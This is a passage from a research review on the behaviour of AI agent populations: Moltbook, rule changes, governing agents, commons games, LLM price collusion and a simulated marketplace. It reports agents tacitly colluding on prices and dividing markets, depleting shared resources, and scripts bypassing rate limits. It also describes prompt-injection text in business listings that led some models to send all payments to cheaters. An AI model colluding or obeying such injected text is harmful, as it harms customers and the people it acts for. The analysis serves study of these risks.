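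The studies contradict each other about rewards. Feng and colleagues say that agents respond strongly to upvotes, because popular agents wrote more after their most upvoted post than before it. Agents with the most karma wrote about 60% of their posts afterwards, compared with about 35% for those in the middle. But if votes had no effect and the top post fell at random, an agent with three posts would write a third of them after it, on average, and an agent with ten would write 45%. The lower figures may only mean that less popular agents posted less. The 60% is higher than chance would give, but Price and colleagues found that accounts that arrived early collected far more upvotes, and an agent whose top post comes early has more posts still to write.

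Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents strayed further from their stated personality after their top post. But they had no control group of agents whose posts went unnoticed, and agents were drifting from their descriptions during their first week anyway. Li, Li and Zhou have the stronger case on rewards because they set out to separate the effect of interaction from ordinary drift. Giving upvotes to randomly chosen posts would settle whether rewards change agents' behavior, and researchers have already run this experiment on a human site.

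### Training text, human prompting or the checklist

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and proposed a private language. One explanation is that language models were trained on many forum threads and robot stories and were imitating them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents' agreeable tone and similar self-descriptions persisted through every change in the site's instructions, and they attribute these traits to the models. That seems likely, but they didn't compare different models under the same instructions.

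People were behind some of the famous posts. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people exploiting Moltbook's security holes staged the post about a secret language. Ning Li traced six viral themes to the accounts that first posted them and found that none of them began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Li's method for identifying autonomous agents is more doubtful. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, so he reasoned that regular posting suggests a program and irregular posting a person stepping in. He measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, he counted the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

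But an agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If it wakes every four hours and posts on a random quarter of those occasions, it scores about 0.87 with no human involvement. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of them to score below 0.5. On 5 February Moltbook also told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours, which could make an agent that follows its instructions exactly look erratic.

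Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same statistic to the 100 busiest accounts that were still active and found 99 of them irregular. The accounts' typical gaps between messages were under four minutes, and many were under one, so the researchers took the irregularity as a sign of scripts sending messages in bursts.

Li's main check used the 44-hour shutdown. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, however, so an early return shows that the owner was paying attention but doesn't establish who wrote the posts. Li's evidence is enough to reject the claim that the famous posts were spontaneous, but the share of agents that people were prompting is still unknown.

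The site's design explains some of the duller patterns. Commenting was on the checklist from the beginning, while upvoting appeared only in a reference file, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Every example post in the instructions was for a community called "general", which ended up with 63.4% of all posts. The examples only partly explain that share, because 64.1% of the posts in "general" were token spam.

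### Whether new rules changed behaviour

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to date six changes. They generally compared the week before each change with the week after, but had only four days of data after the last change.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes, not every four hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
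| 8 February | Caps on agents' first 24 hours | Newcomers' actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in "general" | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Maths puzzle before a post appears; looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160%; spam's share rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist: reply first, upvote, don't post out of habit | Posts fell by 48% |

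They conclude that hard limits work immediately and that agents ignore advice until it becomes a step on the checklist. This is plausible, but the study had no control group, and the site was changing quickly for other reasons.

Before the caps on newcomers, a new agent averaged about 29 comments and 3.8 posts on its first day. Afterwards it averaged 0.4 comments and 3.6 posts. The cap of 20 comments can't by itself explain a drop to 0.4, and the average of 3.6 posts exceeds the cap of three. The largest wave of token spam came the next day, and the number of newcomers nearly tripled. Many of the new accounts were probably scripts that never commented, which would explain much of the 88%.

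The ban on cryptocurrency promotion has a similar problem. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, but their share of "general" fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so the other posts there must have fallen by about 79%. If those other posts are the control group, the ban accounts for only about four percentage points of the 83% fall. Cryptocurrency's share did drop to 15.1% by the week before the maths puzzle, but it then rebounded to 53.1%.

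The puzzle, however, may have worked better than it seems, by keeping most of the extra posts out of sight. After it was introduced, two-thirds of new posts were still waiting for verification, and verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day.

The March checklist made answering comments on an agent's own posts the top priority, yet agents joined 12.7% of the threads on their own posts afterwards, compared with 13.1% before. This is some evidence against the idea that agents do whatever is on the list, though four days may have been too short to see a change.

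Where a rule is applied probably matters more. A script that sends posts straight to Moltbook's server bypasses the checklist, so only the server can stop it. The server doesn't seem to have done so consistently. One account took 58,995 actions in at most 40 days, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, despite the limit on comments. Acting against particular accounts had the clearest success. Li reports that the four accounts behind 32% of comments fell to 0.5% of activity after the platform intervened.

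The site flagged 10% of posts as spam, which was only a fraction of the number of token posts. Ten accounts produced about a fifth of the material that Zerhoudi and colleagues classified as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and those accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Removing them would have reduced this material more than asking agents to vote carefully. The researchers also found what looked like passwords and access keys in public posts, but they couldn't confirm that any still worked. There were fewer than 100 different ones, far fewer than the site's database exposed.

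### Agents that carry out a community's rules

Schlicht's assistant moderated on behalf of the site's founder. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Nathan Schneider suggests that an agent could instead work for the members. He studies how online communities govern themselves and objects to what he calls "implicit feudalism", in which whoever runs the server or creates the group holds nearly all the power.

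Schneider used to favour fixed software that communities could assemble from parts, such as a module for voting out an administrator. Such software would apply rules consistently, but it proved hard to build, and few communities adopted it. He now thinks, reluctantly, that a community could write a constitution in ordinary language and give it to an agent with administrator powers. The constitution might set the vote needed to amend it and explain the community's values for cases nobody foresaw. Members wouldn't need to know how to program, and a large majority could overrule the agent.

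He raises several objections himself. Models carry biases from their training and can answer the same question differently on different days. His own group's research suggests that AI tends to replace the work of running a community with the work of managing the bots. He thinks a well-written constitution could offset some of the bias, but offers no test of this.

Moltbook's agents mostly ignored general advice to upvote good posts. A constitution would contain a lot of general advice, which a governing agent might also ignore, though an agent with only one job might follow it better. An agent that can ban people would also be a tempting target, and members could try to manipulate it through the posts it has to read. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory finding that 2.6% of early Moltbook content contained text designed to hijack any agent that read it. Somebody would still have to hold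 the account and pay for the model, and could quietly change the constitution.

Fixed software could limit the damage. It might let the agent hide a post for a day but require a vote before the agent removes a member. It might also keep a public copy of the constitution that nobody can alter without a vote. A community could also start with a trial in which the agent only recommends decisions, much as Wikipedia tests a new bot on a small number of edits. The trial would have to include members who are trying to fool the agent.

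## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Moltbook's rules changed while spam, security and the number of agents were also changing, so it is hard to tell what effect any one rule had. In an experiment, researchers can run the same agents under two different rules and keep everything else fixed. They can also stop a run halfway, change one sentence in an agent's notes and continue. The groups are small and the tasks simple, but it is much easier to isolate the effect of a single change.

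### Agreeing on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents can settle on a convention with nobody in charge. It used the naming game, which researchers had already tried with people. Most groups had 24 agents running on the same language model. In each round, two randomly selected agents play. Each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent then learns what its partner chose and remembers its last five interactions. Its instructions don't mention a group, so it tries only to match its next partner.

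At the start the agents have no memories, and most pairs fail to match. In a version with two letters, agents switched letters 97% of the time after a failure and kept the same letter 99% of the time after a success. With ten letters, several stay in use for a while. Once one becomes slightly more common, agents that use it match more often and keep it, so it soon spreads through the group. Groups on three of the four models agreed on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, while groups on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

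Some letters won far more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference between them. Agents on Llama 3.1 at first chose M over Q 51% of the time, close to chance. But when an agent had tried M and then Q, and its partner had chosen the other letter each time, it picked M next 85% of the time. When it had tried Q and then M with the same result, it picked Q only 45% of the time. M's share reached 56% by the third interaction and kept growing. Testing agents one at a time, as Wikipedia does in its trials of new bots, would have missed this.

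Ashery and colleagues then filled every agent's memory with one letter and added "committed" agents that always used the other. In groups running Llama 3, a committed minority of 2% (one agent in a group of 48) could be enough to convert everyone else. One group running Llama 2 needed 67%. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of about 25% in an experiment with people. The models weren't tested under quite equal conditions, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions, which probably made their convention easier to overturn.

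An operator who wants to change a default, such as the format agents use for messages, may therefore need only a few bots that never adapt. Norms against spam, like the one some Moltbook agents invoked, differ because a spammer gains by breaking them, whereas nobody in the naming game gains by using the wrong letter.

### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents gain by taking more than their share. Five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, the 50 left grow back to 100. If each takes 15, the 25 left grow to only 50, and the sustainable catch falls to 5 tons each. Two other scenarios apply the same structure to a pasture and to pollution.

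Most groups used up the resource. Even groups using the best model lasted to the end in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did worse when they couldn't talk. A greedy newcomer to a group that had been cooperating made catches more unequal and sometimes caused a collapse.

Another remedy was to tell each agent how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the prompt, which asks the agent to imagine everybody exceeding that amount. The prompt was meant to encourage a kind of moral reasoning, but it also gives the agent a figure it would otherwise have to calculate. Either could explain an improvement. If agents do better because they have the figure, a real site could simply publish its current safe load.

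The 2024 models are now far behind the best, but greater ability doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which examines the same question for a shared energy supply, cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. In some, capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared seven families of models in a public goods game. Suppose four players hold 20 tokens each, and whatever they put into a common pot grows by 60% before they divide it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32. A player who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything gets 44. In the experiment, agents could also spend their own resources on rewarding or punishing one another. Ordinary models sustained cooperation, mainly through rewards, while cooperation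 among reasoning models declined or fluctuated.

One possible explanation is that reasoning models worked out that keeping the tokens would leave them better off, which is the textbook answer for a game played once. That answer is certainly in their training data, so an agent that recognises a famous game may be repeating the known solution, and it might behave differently in an unfamiliar situation with the same incentives.

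Newer versions of the game give agents more say over the rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in GovSim and cites separate work on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation. These versions are closer to the communities Ostrom studied, whose members could change their own rules.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

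Cooperation among sellers can harm everyone else. Calvano and co-authors showed in 2020 that simple programs could learn to charge high prices without anyone telling them to. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score for each possible price and gradually favours the prices that have earned most. But they needed long training, and competitors could easily exploit them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models, which need no such training, would do the same.

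In the experiment, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. When both charge 1.47, the competitive price, neither can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.93. Under the experiment's demand formula, each firm earns about 22 per period at the competitive price and 34 at the monopoly price. But if one firm cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.65, it earns 41 and its rival earns less than 20. High prices are therefore hard to sustain unless each firm expects a price cut to start a price war.

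Each firm's agent received up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It couldn't communicate with its rival except through prices, and wasn't told that the rival was a program. Fish and colleagues tested two instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. Both instructions told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One added that it should avoid actions that "undermine profitability", while the other added that lower prices usually lead to more sales.

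Prices rose above the competitive level under both instructions, but they were much higher under the first, where total profits were close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first instruction also said, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the second instruction didn't work by teaching the agents anything new.

Only about 0.3% of the sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and most of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the game again from there. The agent then set higher prices, which is better evidence that the plans affected prices than the agent's own explanation would be.

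The main runs used GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, but the pattern also appeared with GPT-5.2. A shopkeeper with no wish to collude could use such an agent. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into a cartel, and it answered that it wouldn't.

### Warnings, fines and a third seller

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the game with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three remedies. The first was a warning in the agent's instructions that somebody was monitoring the market. The second deducted damages from a firm's profit, which grew with the size and duration of the overcharging. The third added a seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. The table gives the results for the instruction that had produced higher prices.

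| Remedy | Average price | Position between competitive (0) and monopoly (1) | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price in the last row is 1.38 rather than 1.47 because a third seller increases competition even when nobody is colluding, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from breaking up a tacit understanding. The damages worked although the agents saw only that high prices earned less, and never learned the formula or that a regulator existed. But the simulated regulator knew the competitive price exactly, while a real one would have to estimate it from costs and demand, which firms have good reason to misreport. Garra tested one model with seven runs per condition and calls the results exploratory.

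A larger test concerns firms that divide up a market instead of raising prices directly. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that when two language-model firms could each make two products, they tended to specialise in one each without being told to. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used that game to compare three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the firms' instructions, and public rules that a program enforced. Each condition had 90 runs, in which the two firms used either the same model or different ones, drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

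The enforcement program monitored for signs such as one firm dominating a product. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it for several rounds. A firm that improved could earn credits that reduced its fines. This resembles the graduated sanctions on Ostrom's list, and the penalties could escalate smoothly because a suspended firm could not return under another name.

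Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 6% with enforcement. The difference between no rules and the ban could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5 Mini's average collusion score was worse under the ban. The threat of enforcement wasn't enough by itself, since the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, imposing 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion by concentration and specialisation, the same two things their program punished firms for. A firm could therefore learn to improve its score by making a little of each product, while still holding back total output to keep prices up. Total profits fell by 16%, as one would expect if there was less collusion, but the fines may account for some of that fall. The prices customers paid would be a better test of whether collusion decreased.

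In the enforced condition, every firm also received a notice each round about its status and possible penalties, so the study can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders. Garra's unexplained deductions suggest that losing money affects agents' behavior even without reminders. In both studies, telling agents not to collude reduced collusion less than making it unprofitable did.

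### A market where the first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent might receive a request for a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searches, questions some businesses, receives offers and pays for one. The customer benefits only if the order meets every requirement.

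Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost as well as possible when the search returned the three best matches. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

Agents also accepted the first offer they received in 60–100% of cases, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues reported that being first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in one test. In a related test of search rankings, the competing businesses were identical. If the offers were identical too, a customer lost nothing by taking the first, but businesses would still have a reason to spend money on replying a fraction of a second sooner, as trading firms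 do.

A marketplace could hold all offers for a few seconds and deliver them together, similar to the remedy Budish and colleagues proposed for exchanges. This might work, because the order of businesses in a list made little difference to the leading models, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test it.

Some businesses in the simulation cheated with fake awards, invented reviews, or descriptions containing text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the cheating business. Newer models may resist better, but people who can afford only a cheap agent would still need the marketplace to remove such text.

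### People among AI agents

The best-known experiment with mixed groups used very simple bots. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, arranged players in networks of 20 and asked each to choose a different colour from their neighbours. In some networks, three of the players were bots. When the bots were in central positions and chose at random 10% of the time, groups typically solved the problem in less than half the time all-human groups took. People often settle on colours that suit their own neighbours while a conflict remains elsewhere, and an occasional random choice can get the group unstuck.

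Those bots were only 15% of the players. Two experiments from September 2026 raised the share above one half, so they are the most relevant to spaces where agents are the majority. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), players repeatedly chose between two roads. A trip took 20 minutes on an empty road and 100 minutes if everyone used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

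Ezaki and colleagues began with groups of 50 agents on GPT-5.4 mini. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. They then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the same message and switch. Trips rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents took the other road to avoid the expected crowd. Any one of them could have cut its trip to about 26 minutes by taking the named road. Each agent could see its own slow trips, yet the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds.

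Groups of 20 people who received the same warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people regularly took the recommended road and others regularly avoided it, so the two roads stayed nearly balanced. Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents, with eight groups at each ratio of people to agents. The table also shows all-human and all-agent groups, which they ran separately.

| AI agents among 20 players | Average trip, everyone | People | AI agents |
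|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 min | 62 min | – |
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 62 min | 57 min | 67 min |
| 15 | 71 min | 44 min | 80 min |
| 20 | 96 min | – | 96 min |

If all 15 agents take one road, their trip lasts 20 + 80 × 15/20, or 80 minutes, and the five people on the other road need only 40. People came close to this without knowing how many agents they were playing with. Their average guesses of the agents' share were between 63% and 69% whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%. At least in this game, an automated majority mostly hurt the agents' own side, so if the agents had been working for clients, those clients would have had the longer trips.

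The effect depends partly on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning added only three to five minutes to trips. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing reduced trips under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents using GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. As in the public goods game, reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. All the agents were also told to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the second-guessing.

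Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In all-agent groups of 20, trips averaged 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the rest saw the previous day's travel times, 71 minutes when none received it, and 95 minutes when all did. As with the slightly random bots of 2017, some variety among the agents helped. A platform could send different agents different information, but it would have to explain to some operators why their agents got the less useful message.

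The other experiment in which agents made up more than half of a group concerned language. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), members of groups of 24 described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds, with a new random partner each time. Agreement scores measured how similar the final descriptions were. The score was 0.70 in the all-human group, 0.75 with three agents, 0.53 with eight, 0.59 with 12 and 0.73 with 18.

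The group with 18 agents agreed about as well as the group with three, but on a different kind of description. The group with three agents described the shape in terms such as a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 listed triangles and squares, and the people in it were less happy with the result. So high agreement in a mostly automated space doesn't show that the people there had much influence on the outcome.

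The rise and fall in agreement is much less certain. Chen and colleagues seem to have run only one group at each share, so an unusually stubborn group could account for a dip. When they switched the agents to a smaller model in a group with eight agents, the score was 0.73 instead of 0.53. The smaller model could have caused that difference, as they argue, or it could reflect variation between groups.

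In most of the groups, people were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they believed to be an AI. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that in a public goods game with three people and one bot, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the AI label didn't. The two results are compatible because players in the public goods game saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the supposed AI had contributed, while the people describing shapes judged one partner at a time.

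### The missing operators

Nearly all of these groups ran on copies of a single model, so the agents may have been more alike than they would be in a real market. Yet Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of different models divided the market about as often as identical pairs. Using models from several suppliers may therefore do more to prevent crowding than collusion, because any difference between agents reduces crowding, whereas agents can collude once each notices that staying out of the other's part of the market is profitable. Neither study tested a large group with many different models.

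The games were also short and simplified. Agents in the simulated marketplace had no memory of earlier dealings with a business, so bad service couldn't damage its reputation. A model's training data may also have included descriptions of the situation being tested. Ezaki and colleagues found the same crowding when they used invented road names, but changing the names doesn't disguise the structure of the situation. Fish and colleagues raise the possibility that future pricing agents could learn to collude from published research on collusion.

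Nobody in these experiments ran the agents for a living, which is the largest omission for questions of accountability. A fine was just a number in an agent's instructions. A real company that lost a month's profit would probably rewrite those instructions, switch models or turn the agent off, so fines might work better than they did in the simulations. The company might also try to hide the collusion, or open a second account after a suspension.

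An experiment could recruit people as operators and pay them whatever their agents earn. The operators would write their agents' instructions and could change them between rounds. New accounts would be free in half of the markets and would require a deposit in the other half, which operators would lose if they were banned. If bans and fines worked only in the markets with deposits, the result would be the first direct evidence from AI agents for what Friedman and Resnick's theory predicts about cheap identities.
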